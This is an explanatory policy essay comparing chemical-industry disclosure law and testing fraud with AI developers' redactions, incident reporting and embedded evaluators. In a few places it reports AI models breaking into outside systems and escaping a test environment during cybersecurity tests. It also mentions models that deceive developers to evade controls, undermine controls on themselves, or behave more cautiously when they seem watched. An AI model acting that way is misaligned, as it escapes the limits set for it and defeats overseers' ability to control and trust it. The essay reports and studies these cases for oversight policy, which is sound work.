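On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, access similar to an employee's. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic could not veto publication of METR's conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the company could still require redactions of certain sensitive findings. METR's first report under the arrangement shows how these two terms can be compatible.

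METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Even so, it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

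A reader can therefore learn what METR concluded and how much of the support is missing, but cannot check the reasoning. METR considered much of the hidden evidence open to several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

Anthropic wrote in the public version of its August risk report that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". This was defensible, but it left out how close the estimate was to 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on METR's findings, compares this statement with the private version, where Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and thought "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less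 than two".

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, a judgement outsiders could not have made with confidence from the public version alone.

### How much developers redact

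No agency counts the redactions in documents developers publish under SB 53. The yearly report that California's Office of Emergency Services must produce from January 2027 covers only safety incidents. An outsider could count the redactions, since developers must describe them, but the total would not show how many were justified.

METR's notes on individual reports give some idea of how much redactions vary. Anthropic's public risk report from early 2026 left out five passages that METR had read (METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, 2026). For another Anthropic report, on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, METR received the full text and discussed the public version's redactions in its review (METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, 2026). A pilot study then examined the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic,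 Google, Meta and OpenAI might run out of control. The evaluators stated in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to the conclusions.

The contrast with November is probably mostly due to the difference in subject. A company can discuss how it guards against a misbehaving agent without telling rivals how to build a better model, but evidence about how fast its research is moving is close to the core of its business. If that is right, the heaviest redactions will be on whether AI is speeding up its own development, which some of the same companies describe as a leading source of risk.

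### Commercial secrets and dangerous details

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything. Some information could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. The state laws accept both in one clause and treat them alike, but the two reasons call for different rules.

A working method for getting past a model's refusals to discuss nerve agents is dangerous in the wrong hands, whoever owns it. It may stay so for years, and each additional reader adds some risk. The harm from disclosing a training technique falls on the company and fades as rivals catch up. Officials can read about the technique without much danger if they keep it confidential. Putting an expiry date on redactions therefore suits commercial secrets much better than dangerous details. So does requiring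 payment, as when pesticide makers have to compensate a rival for using its data.

Some redactions are hard to classify as either commercial secrecy or safety measures. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That sounds like commercial secrecy, since the information would benefit competitors. But Amodei has called on the industry to slow down, and a company that believes faster rivals make the world less safe could sincerely describe the same redaction as a safety measure. An official who accepted that reasoning would have to accept it for almost anything that helps a company compete. It would be better for developers to state the ground for each redaction, and who could misuse the information and how. The state laws may already require some of this through their requirement to describe the "character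 and justification" of a redaction, though no court has yet interpreted the phrase.

### What chemical law has that AI law lacks

TSCA now requires firms to justify most confidentiality claims, and the three state AI laws require developers to justify their redactions. TSCA is stricter, because a chemical firm must meet a fixed legal test and certify its claim, while an AI developer describes its redactions in its own words. The AI laws are better for readers in one way, because the developer's description appears in the published document, whereas some chemical firms have blacked out even their reasons.

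AI law has no equivalent of EPA's review of trade-secret claims. In Illinois, an auditor might do some of this work from 2028 but cannot reject a redaction. The EU's AI Office is in the best position to add a review, since it already holds the full reports and would only have to compare them with the public summaries.

The state laws also set no expiry date for redactions. Chemical firms now have to renew many of their confidentiality claims after ten years, but an AI developer that does nothing keeps its secret indefinitely. After five years, the state laws let it destroy the only copy that could show whether the redaction was justified. AI changes fast enough that most commercial secrets would have lost their value well before then. A law could make redactions lapse after two or three years unless the developer renewed them, with a separate and longer period for dangerous details.

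AI law also lacks a rule like the one that keeps firms from hiding most of a health and safety study. The closest equivalent would require developers to publish each result of their evaluations for catastrophic risk, along with the number of attempts, the human baseline and the score that would have changed their decision. They could withhold the test questions and their methods of getting the best performance from the model. None of the state AI laws lets emergency officials see redacted text when they need it, as TSCA does with confidential information.

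All of these safeguards apply only to information that a firm has to submit. The state AI laws require only summaries of a developer's risk assessments, and the developer describes its approach in its own words in its framework. It can leave out an awkward result without redacting anything, so it doesn't have to justify the omission or keep a full version. Hattingh counts this freedom in favour of the proposed exception because it keeps the burden on companies low. It also means that strict review of redactions, on its own, would encourage developers to write shorter documents. Chemical law could limit secrecy about health studies because its regulators could define a health study and, in Europe, specify which ones a firm had to submit.

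## Duties to report bad findings

Section 8(e) of TSCA requires any company that makes, imports, processes or distributes a chemical in the United States to inform EPA "immediately" when it obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that the chemical presents a substantial risk to health or the environment. The company must send this report, which EPA calls a substantial-risk notice, even if nobody has asked for the information, unless it knows that EPA already has it. An AI developer, by contrast, can often leave an awkward test result out of the documents it publishes.

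### What sets off a notice

The duty to report can apply before a firm is sure that a chemical is dangerous. EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991) explains that a firm usually has reasonable support for a conclusion before it can reach that conclusion. The firm has to weigh how serious an effect is and how likely it is to occur, and the more serious the effect, the less exposure matters. If a chemical causes cancer or birth defects in animals, EPA presumes that people come into contact with it. When deciding whether to report, the firm should not wait for a full risk assessment or consider the chemical's economic benefits.

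EPA's *Toxic Substances Control Act Section 8(e)*, a set of questions and answers, gives rough thresholds for short-term poisoning, based on the swallowed dose that kills half of the test animals. Below 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, the firm should report the result whatever the exposure. Between 50 and 500, the decision depends on how much contact people have with the chemical, and above 500 the firm need not report. Eastman's figure for crude MCHM was 825, so that result alone created no duty to report. Its 1990 repeated-dose study needed a separate judgement, because EPA asks firms to consider reporting any toxic effects they see in such studies.

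In practice, "immediately" meant within 15 working days until 2003, when EPA changed the deadline to 30 calendar days. In an emergency, such as a large spill, the firm has to telephone as soon as it learns of it.

The firm judges whether a finding must be reported. According to EPA's *Reporting Requirements*, the employees and officers who manage a firm's reporting can face personal civil or criminal liability. If the firm has no internal procedure for passing findings up, every employee is responsible for reporting. Outside laboratories and consultants that run the tests have no duty to report. EPA can punish a firm for misjudging a finding only if it learns that the finding exists.

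### The audit programme of 1991

By 1991 EPA had found that some firms were explaining away serious findings, either by deciding that other evidence outweighed them or by reasoning that a chemical still in development could not harm anyone. Companies replied that EPA had changed its interpretation of the law and that its high penalties discouraged them from searching their old files. EPA denied changing its interpretation but offered them a one-time deal.

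A firm that joined agreed to search its files and hand over every study it should have reported. It paid $15,000 for each study of effects in humans and $6,000 for each other study, up to $1 million in total. EPA charged no further penalty for reporting those studies late. The firm had to accept that each late report was a violation and waive its right to a hearing, and it still faced full penalties for anything it wrongly withheld. It also had to justify its secrecy claims at once, 25 years before Congress required this for most claims under TSCA.

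The cap made thorough searches cheaper, because a firm reached it after 167 animal studies and could report further studies at no extra cost. Lyndon, in *Secrecy and Access in an Innovation Intensive Economy*, cites a 1997 press report that manufacturers handed in 11,000 old, unpublished studies and reports of adverse reactions between 1991 and 1996.

The submission of 11,000 documents was a good result for disclosure, but it also suggests that the duty to report had worked badly for more than a decade. The documents did not necessarily reveal 11,000 serious dangers, since a firm near the penalty cap had good reason to submit doubtful cases and settle them cheaply.

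### What DuPont and 3M knew

PFAS have been in non-stick pans, stain-resistant fabrics, food packaging and firefighting foam. The two best known are PFOA and PFOS. DuPont used PFOA, which it called C8, to make Teflon. PFOS forms when chemicals in 3M's fabric coating Scotchgard break down. Both persist in the environment and build up in the body.

*The Devil they Knew* (Gaber, Bero and Woodruff, 2023) compares 39 internal company documents from 1961 to 2006 with published research. The table combines some of its findings with reporting by ProPublica, an American news organisation that interviewed former 3M scientists.

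| Date | What the company found | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | DuPont: Teflon materials enlarged rats' livers at low doses | Advised staff to handle them "with extreme care" |
| 1970 | DuPont: C8 was "highly toxic when inhaled" | Kept the finding internal |
| 1970s | 3M: a fairly low daily dose of PFOS could kill a monkey within weeks, and blood from the general public contained PFOS | Kept the results secret, even from many of its own staff |
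| 1979 | DuPont: two dogs died two days after a single dose of a salt of PFOA | Kept the report private |
| 1981 | DuPont: of eight babies born to exposed workers, two had birth defects, both affecting the eyes | Moved women away from C8 and told staff it knew of no birth defects that C8 had caused |
| 1990 | DuPont: C8 caused testicular tumours in rats | Did not publish the result |

The 1961 and 1970 findings came before TSCA. Eight births are too few to prove anything, but section 8(e) does not require proof. A 1981 study also found eye defects in the offspring of rats given C8. Birth defects are among the effects that EPA says firms should report without further evaluation.

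DuPont seems to have required stronger evidence of harm before reporting than the law did. In the late 1970s its company doctor found raised liver enzymes nearly four times as often in workers near Teflon production as in workers elsewhere. DuPont sent the samples to two laboratories, which used different ranges for a normal result, and adopted the more permissive range. It then reported internally that there was "no conclusive evidence" of a health problem. Section 8(e) required only that the evidence reasonably support a finding that there was one. In 1991, the year EPA opened its audit programme, DuPont decided that its review of C8 contamination around the plant did not call for a notice.

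Gaber and colleagues write that the industry knew about the toxicity forty years before the public health community. This is consistent with the evidence on harm to people, which independent scientists did not publicly establish until 2011. It overstates the gap for animals, because the same article cites published studies from the 1980s that found liver damage and tumours. Gaber and colleagues also got their documents from a lawyer who was suing DuPont, so the record is selective. The companies did disclose some findings. 3M's medical director published the finding that workers had fluorochemicals in their blood in 1980, and 3M reported it to EPA.

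### How the findings came out

EPA got much of its evidence against DuPont from a private lawsuit. In 1998 the Tennant family sued the company over waste from its plant in West Virginia. Their lawyer, Robert Bilott, obtained internal documents through discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant records. EWG, an environmental campaign group, reports that he gave them to EPA in 2001. Minnesota's lawsuit against 3M later made that company's records public, including some showing that it found PFAS in fish in the 1970s, according to PFAS Project's *3M Knew About the Dangers of PFOA and PFOS Decades Ago* (2018).

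In December 2005 DuPont agreed to pay $10.25 million, which EPA (2005) called its largest civil administrative penalty under any environmental law, and to spend $6.25 million on environmental projects. Seven of the eight counts concerned section 8(e) and covered information DuPont had obtained between 1981 and 2004. Four of the eight counts rested on information EPA got only after it had begun the case. A spokesperson said DuPont had interpreted the reporting rules differently from EPA, and the company admitted no liability (*DuPont PFOA Settlement Includes $16.5 Million in Fines, Upgrades*).

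EPA tried to use the settlement to obtain missing data. The largest project, worth $5 million, was to test whether nine of DuPont's products break down into PFOA. According to EPA's *E.I. DuPont de Nemours and Company and The Chemours Company PFOA Settlements*, the independent laboratory made several attempts to characterise the chemicals. In 2013 EPA and DuPont agreed to spend the remaining $1.5 million on instruments for two universities instead.

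In the late 1990s a 3M chemist, Kris Hansen, tested samples from dozens of American blood banks and found PFOS in every one. Starting in May 1998, the company told EPA that it had measured these chemicals in the general population and in wildlife. EPA asked for 3M's unpublished studies in 2000, and the company sent more than 1,300 that year. 3M then checked its files for anything it should have reported under section 8(e).

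The audit produced 234 studies, and 3M paid penalties on them at the rates EPA had set in 1991, unadjusted for inflation. EPA's *Consent Agreement and Final Order* (2006) put the total at $1,521,983, including ten smaller counts. 3M neither admitted nor denied breaking the law, and EPA did not determine whether any of the 234 should have been submitted as a notice. 3M had also taken part in the 1991 programme. One phase of the new audit focused on studies done after that programme's cut-off date and turned up 26.

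Both penalties were small compared with the business. Gaber and colleagues report that DuPont disclosed revenue of $1 billion a year from PFOA, presumably from products it made with the chemical. DuPont's fine, for not reporting information it had held for up to 23 years, was less than four days of that revenue. According to ProPublica, after 3M learned that PFOS was toxic and was accumulating in people, it made tens of millions of pounds of PFOS and chemicals that turn into it.

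Private claims cost DuPont far more than the EPA fine. A class action settlement required the company to fund a panel of scientists, which linked PFOA to kidney cancer, testicular cancer and other diseases. The personal injury claims that followed came to $670.7 million for more than 3,500 people, about 65 times the fine. Most of that money came decades after the first internal warnings.

### Asking every firm the same questions

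Section 8(e) left it to DuPont and 3M to decide what was worth reporting. In 2023 EPA issued a PFAS rule, ordered by Congress in a defence law, that requires firms to report whether or not they think the chemical is dangerous. Any firm that made or imported PFAS, or products containing them, between 2011 and 2022 must report what it made, how much, for what uses, how it disposed of the waste, and what it knows about health effects and workers' exposure.

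EPA has not yet received the answers. The reporting period was to run from November 2024 to May 2025, but EPA has postponed it three times, once under President Biden and twice under President Trump. *Senate blocks move to scrap new PFAS reporting deadline* (Borst, 2026) attributes the delays to an outdated website that could not handle the expected volume of reports. Congress gave EPA $17 million to update it. On 5 August 2026 the Senate voted 48 to 50 against a resolution that would have undone the third delay.

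The scope of the rule is also in doubt. In November 2025 EPA proposed to exempt imported articles, by-products, impurities, chemicals for research, and PFAS at concentrations of 0.1 per cent or less. Industry's complaint about cost is reasonable, since EPA expected compliance to cost companies nearly $1 billion (Bergeson 2026, *What Is Happening with EPA's TSCA Section 8(a)(7) PFAS Reporting Rule?*). On 20 November 2026 Bergeson was still setting out the possible next steps.

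Even as originally written, the rule would miss most of the history that prompted it, because 3M had stopped making PFOS by 2002. It also requires firms to report only what they already know, so a firm that never tested its chemical has no health data to send.

### When it pays not to know

A firm that must report what it finds can escape the duty by not looking. Creager quotes Mary Lyndon's 1989 remark that "ignorance of toxicity may be an advantage to a product". In her 2007 article, Lyndon adds that firms have an interest in avoiding scrutiny even when they have no commercial secret to protect, because disclosure may reveal the social costs of their business. She cites Wendy Wagner's *Commons Ignorance* (2004) for its analysis of how law and markets encourage firms to obscure risks.

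A small extension of the earlier formula for testing shows how this works. Suppose a study costs $0.5 million (*c*) and has a 20 per cent chance of a bad result (*q*). A clean result brings in $0.5 million of extra sales (*G*). A bad result lets the firm change the product early and avoid $4 million in later injury claims (*A*). If the firm could keep a bad result to itself, the study would be worth

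(1 − *q*)*G* + *qA* − *c* = 0.4 + 0.8 − 0.5 = $0.7 million,

so the firm would run it. Now suppose that it must report a bad result, and that the report costs it $10 million in restrictions, further tests and lost customers (*L*). The value of the study falls by *qL*, or $2 million, to −$1.3 million. Even a free study would lose the firm $0.8 million, so nobody finds out whether the chemical is harmful.

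One remedy is for lawmakers to make the test compulsory, as REACH does for listed endpoints. If the chance of a check is 20 per cent, the earlier penalty formula gives a minimum fine of $5.2 million for skipping this study, four times the $1.3 million the firm saves.

Courts can also hold firms liable for harm they should have discovered, which raises *A*, the claims a firm avoids by finding out early. In this example, *A* would have to exceed $10.5 million for the study to pay off. If the claims arrive 20 years later and the firm discounts them at 5 per cent a year, the threshold rises to about $28 million. DuPont's bill was far larger than that, but many victims never learn which chemical made them ill.

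Section 8(e) contains a weaker version of this idea. EPA treats a firm as knowing what a prudent person in its position could reasonably be expected to know, and says deliberate avoidance is no excuse. But it says the section does not require firms to search for information. The prudent-person standard can be used against a manager who refuses to open a laboratory report, but it is much harder to use against a firm that never ordered the study.

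Protected disclosure lowers *L*. The 1991 programme reduced the penalty for reporting late, and firms submitted 11,000 documents. But in the example, most of *L* comes from restrictions and lost customers, and a regulator can hardly promise to ignore a danger because a firm reported it. The firm would run the study only if *L* fell below $3.5 million. Firms may also hold findings back if they expect another amnesty. EPA called the 1991 offer a one-time programme, yet in 1999 it signed an audit agreement with 3M on similar terms.

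DuPont and 3M tested their chemicals for decades and withheld the results, rather than avoiding the tests. In the example, a firm that thinks nobody will catch it does the same, because it can run the study and keep the $0.7 million. Stricter enforcement alone might therefore have led the two companies to test less, so the law needs a duty to test as well as a duty to report.

### What AI developers must report

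California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days after it discovers a "critical safety incident" to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services, and less time if people are in imminent danger. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure Mandating Standardized Disclosure and Transparency Practices* (2025) lists the main kinds of incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or alters or steals them, and this causes death or injury;
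- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury.

The act also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

From January 2027, New York will give large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code of Practice sets the deadline for the first report at two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment.

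All of these deadlines are shorter than the 30 days in chemical law, but they mostly apply to incidents rather than test findings. A chemical firm has to report tumours in rats even if no person has fallen ill. Under California's law, an AI developer has not had an incident if an evaluation finds that its model could help someone build a biological weapon. The state may learn of that result only from the developer's own summaries, if at all. A rule closer to section 8(e) would make developers report, within 30 days, any evaluation that reasonably supports a conclusion of substantial risk, whether or not they plan to release the model.

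AI developers also have an incentive not to look for problems, though its strength varies. They gain more from testing than a solvent maker does, because learning what their models can do helps them sell the models. They gain less from watching for accidents. California's 15-day reporting deadline runs from when the developer discovers an incident, so a company that keeps poor records of what its AI agents do will have fewer incidents to report.

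The public also sees less under California's AI law than under chemical law. EPA puts a redacted copy of each substantial-risk notice in its public files, but California exempts AI incident reports from its public records law. The attorney general or the emergency office may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. There is a case for some secrecy, since a report might describe a weakness that others could exploit, but the state could still publish an edited version once the developer has fixed the problem.

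### Who may speak up

California protects employees who report dangers if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not use a contract to stop them from telling the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate, or punish them for doing so. Large developers must also set up an anonymous internal reporting channel.

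Kris Hansen, an analytical chemist at 3M, might not have qualified for protection under a rule like that. She found PFOS while testing blood samples, and her managers repeatedly questioned her results. After she presented them to 3M's chief executive in 1999, she says, the company gave the research to another scientist and told her not to ask questions about the samples she analysed. An AI engineer who found a dangerous behaviour while fixing something else could be in the same position. The rule also does not protect people who tell a journalist or an outside researcher.

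Chemical law puts more pressure on individuals because those who manage a firm's reporting can be personally liable if the firm fails to file a required notice. That gives them a reason to insist on reporting when a lawyer advises silence. According to Hansen's notes, 3M's lawyers had urged an earlier laboratory team not to admit that the chemical in people's blood was 3M's.

### Agents that left their test environments

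In the summer of 2026, Axios' *AI's manifesto war* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their advanced models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The companies disclosed this themselves, whereas EPA received DuPont's documents from an opposing lawyer.

California's law probably did not require a report. The categories that depend on death or injury do not apply if nobody was hurt, and the one that depends on deception may not apply either, since a model can break into someone else's system without deceiving its developer. If either company did file a report, the public records exemption would keep outsiders from reading it, so they cannot tell whether the state learned of the break-ins before the public did.

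In Europe the five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches might apply, but only if the AI Act covers a model during testing. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the European Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models, and that some lawyers think the act's research exemption covers such tests. In December Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

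An investigation may well be justified, but it also raises *L* for the next developer deciding whether to disclose an escape. The Commission could limit that effect by lowering fines when developers disclose promptly and completely, and by penalising concealed incidents much more heavily than reported ones. EPA charged a flat $6,000 per late study, with little distinction between an oversight and a finding that a firm had deliberately withheld.

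## Who carries out the tests

A firm can meet every duty to test and report and still send the regulator fabricated results. In the 1970s, the largest contract toxicology laboratory in the United States fabricated results for years.

### Industrial Bio-Test

Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT), of Northbrook, Illinois, ran more than a third of American toxicology tests at its height. Makers of drugs, pesticides and household products hired it to do the animal studies that regulators wanted. In 1976 Adrian Gross, a pathologist at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), became suspicious of an IBT rat study of the arthritis drug Naprosyn and asked for the laboratory's records. They did not support its reports, some of which contained measurements that nobody had made. A faulty watering system soaked one animal room so often that staff called it the Swamp. Some animals were marked "TBD",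 which staff said meant "too badly decomposed", because the rats had rotted before anyone examined them.

Government auditors later examined 867 of IBT's studies and rejected 618, or 71 per cent. In 1983 a federal jury in Chicago convicted three former IBT officials of fraud. One of the three had worked for Monsanto before and after IBT, and one of the fabricated studies concerned an ingredient in Monsanto's deodorant soap.

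Most of the products stayed on sale and in use while EPA spent about seven years separating the valid studies from the invalid ones, which it told pesticide makers to repeat. Some of the new studies revealed hazards. Monsanto's replacement tests of the weedkiller alachlor found tumours in laboratory animals, and Canada cancelled the weedkiller's registration in 1985.

The fraud lasted because customers and agencies read only the final reports. A company that received a clean result had little reason to ask how IBT got it, and a laboratory that kept finding problems could lose business to one that didn't.

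### Good laboratory practice

Regulators responded with rules called good laboratory practice (GLP). The FDA's version took effect in 1979, and the EPA issued its own in 1983. In 1981 the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, agreed on common principles so its members could accept each other's studies. REACH requires new toxicity tests to follow GLP.

In a 90-day rat study under good laboratory practice (GLP), one named scientist, the study director, is responsible for the whole study. Before the first dose, the director signs a written plan that sets out the doses, the number of animals and what the laboratory will measure. Technicians sign and date each weight as they record it, and any correction must leave the original entry legible. Quality staff who have no part in the study inspect the work in progress and compare the final report with the raw data. The laboratory then archives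 the data, the tissue samples and the plan, which EPA's pesticide rules require to be kept for as long as the company holds the registration. A government inspector can reconstruct any study from this archive years later, and would find a tissue sample missing if a rat had rotted in its cage.

GLP thus gives good evidence that the laboratory did what its report describes, but not that the study was the right one to do. In 2008 the FDA judged bisphenol A (BPA), an ingredient of plastics that acts weakly like oestrogen, to be safe in food packaging, relying mainly on two large, industry-funded GLP studies. The next year more than 30 scientists objected that one of these had used a strain of rat that hardly responds to oestrogen. Rochelle Tyl, who led the studies, replied that they used far more animals than the academic studies and followed validated methods. Both points can be true, since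 a large, well-documented study can still use an unsuitable strain.

Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) also depends on the inspectors. In 2019, former employees of LPT, a GLP-certified laboratory in Hamburg, alleged that it had falsified results. Years of routine inspections had not uncovered the alleged falsification. Inspectors also have no reason to look for a study that a company never submitted.

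### Registering a study before it starts

The European Union addressed the problem of missing studies after more than a million people signed a petition against the weedkiller glyphosate in 2017. The petition also asked that public authorities, instead of manufacturers, commission the studies used to approve pesticides. The EU left that task with the manufacturers, but a 2019 regulation required them to announce their studies in advance. The regulation covers pesticides, food additives and other products that the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assesses, and applies to studies commissioned since 27 March 2021.

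Suppose a company orders a rat study of a new pesticide from an Italian laboratory. The company and the laboratory must each enter the study in EFSA's database, with its title, scope, starting date and planned end. If the study goes badly and the company leaves it out of the application without a good reason, EFSA treats the application as invalid. The company can apply again with the study included, but EFSA waits six months before it considers the new application. For a new product that would earn €4 million a year, the delay costs the company about €2 million, as much as the fine needed to deter a skipped study in the earlier REACH example.

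The rule addresses a problem that Mie and Rudén, two Swedish researchers, reported in 2023. Companies had sent American regulators 35 studies of whether pesticides harm the developing brain but had not disclosed nine of them to European authorities. Seven of the nine had affected or could have affected the European assessment. Most of these studies are much older than the database. Even if the new duty had existed then, it might not have covered them all, because it applies to studies meant to support an application in the EU, and a company could argue that it had ordered a study only for American regulators.

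It is still hard to judge how well the database works. Long animal studies take years, so many applications still rely on studies from before 2021. The visible effects have mostly concerned paperwork, with EFSA turning back some applications because a study was missing from the database or entered late. Nobody appears to have counted the unfavourable studies that the rule has exposed, and there will be few to count if it deters companies from hiding them. The rule did not cover industrial chemicals, but an EU regulation adopted in late 2025 to set up a common data platform for chemicals is due to extend study notification to them.

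### Do industry-funded studies find less harm?

BPA is the best-known case. In 2005 Frederick vom Saal, a biologist who had published early evidence that low doses of BPA were harmful, reviewed 115 animal studies of low doses with Claude Hughes. An effect was reported in 94 of the 104 government-funded studies and in none of the 11 industry-funded ones. If each industry-funded study had a 90 per cent chance of finding an effect, all 11 would fail to find one about once in a hundred billion times, so luck does not explain the difference.

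The disagreement could still have causes other than dishonesty. The industry's studies came from few laboratories, and some used the insensitive strain of rat. Universities tend to publish positive findings and leave negative ones unpublished, which inflates the figure of 94. The US government later paid for both sides of a joint test, which removed the difference in funding. An FDA laboratory raised rats on BPA for up to two years under GLP and shared animals and tissue with university scientists. In 2018 the FDA concluded that its own part showed minimal effects at low doses, while several of the university teams reported effects at the lowest dose. So some of the disagreement comes from what each side measures and what it counts as harm.

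The evidence on glyphosate is similarly split. In 2019 the agricultural economist Charles Benbrook compared the studies two agencies had used to judge whether glyphosate damages genes. EPA had relied mostly on unpublished studies from manufacturers, 99 per cent of which found no damage. The World Health Organization's cancer agency had relied on published studies, 70 per cent of which found damage. But many of the published studies tested the finished products that people spray, whereas EPA concentrated on the pure ingredient. Benbrook has been an expert witness for people suing Monsanto.

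The evidence best fits a funding effect that works mainly through which studies firms choose to run and which they submit. Notification addresses selective submission. To address the choice of study, a regulator has to specify the test, down to details such as the strain of rat.

### Who tests frontier models

AI developers run most of the tests themselves. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4 in 2023, and for GPT-5 it had outsiders test areas including deception, cyberattacks and the planning of laboratory work. Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, is the best-funded public body that regularly tests models, and the US Commerce Department has a smaller centre. Nonprofits such as METR and Transluce, the research company Apollo Research, and consultancies such as Accenture make up most of the remaining testers.

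Until this autumn, outside evaluators usually worked from their own offices. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let them work inside the companies. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Six people from Apollo will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce will spend six weeks from early December reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception.

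Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access", but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to that. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any real conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

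| Tester | Who pays it | Who decides what it sees |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | British government | The developer; in September 2026 the White House also intervened |
| METR at Anthropic | Its donors; METR says it takes no money from developers | Anthropic, which offers access similar to an employee's |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce itself, though OpenAI covers computing and equipment | OpenAI, which rules on each request for more |
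| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, with no common standard yet |

The tester's identity can change the result. In August, Transluce gave models the same tasks while varying who seemed to be asking. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the effects were small on average, but that models answered more cautiously when the user seemed to work for an AI company. An evaluator working inside OpenAI may therefore see slightly better behaviour than the public does.

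### How much an auditor can rule out

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four "AI Assurance Levels" for how much confidence an audit deserves. At the first level, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. The paper describes this as the best current practice and recommends it as a minimum for all frontier AI. At the second level, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's word and examines the company as a whole, including models it uses only internally. The paper recommends that the leading developers reach this level soon. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible, and only at the fourth could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company.

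On this scale, no AI audit yet exists that could rule out fraud like that at Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT). Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) rules do not rule it out either, but GLP inspectors can at least compare a report with signed records and stored tissue. Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to lapse when the facts behind them change, which may happen within days.

Many of the people who signed the paper have a stake in its advice. Brundage runs AVERI, an institute devoted to AI auditing, and the other authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, the AI Underwriting Company and the testing firm UL Solutions. Demand for these organizations' work would grow if governments adopted the proposal. The scale is still useful, and it makes clear how little today's audits can establish.

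Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured what an auditor gains from better access. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to do the auditor's job. They varied how much of the model a probe could access, from the model's answers alone to its internal layers, as well as how many questions the probe could ask and how large it was, as a stand-in for computing power. They then identified the combinations that gave equally good audits, to see when one resource could replace another.

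How much deeper access helped depended on the task. In measuring whether a model treats two groups of people differently, extra questions and computing power helped more than seeing the model's internals, so a developer that refuses deep access could offer more of those instead. Access was decisive in a task close to IBT's fraud, where the probe had to tell whether a developer had reported the model's real answer to a question or its answer to a different one. In detecting lies by language models, most of the improvement came from the first step of access to the internal layers. With unfamiliar kinds of lie, more access did not always help, though more computing power did.

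The first two tasks used small models the researchers had trained themselves, and the lie test used four open models well short of the frontier. A better probe might also get more out of the same access. Still, the results are a reason to base an auditor's access on the question they have to answer. An auditor checking a developer's honesty needs to see inside the model, while one measuring an average may need only a larger budget.

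Actual investigations have had much less access. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating seven questions agreed in advance. Goyal and colleagues report that the three could not query the main model involved.

Deep access creates a security risk for the developer, because an evaluator that holds its secrets becomes a target. METR disclosed two security incidents this year. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

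### Who pays and who chooses

Chemical law mostly lets the manufacturer choose the laboratory and pay it, as IBT's customers did, which gives the laboratory a reason to please the manufacturer. GLP rules left that incentive in place but made the work easier to check. AI evaluators have much less to check against, so it matters more who pays them.

On 18 September Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic said in the announcement that pooled or government money would be better, but that neither exists yet. It also acknowledges, in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), that there are no standards for what embedded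 evaluators may see or how they should report.

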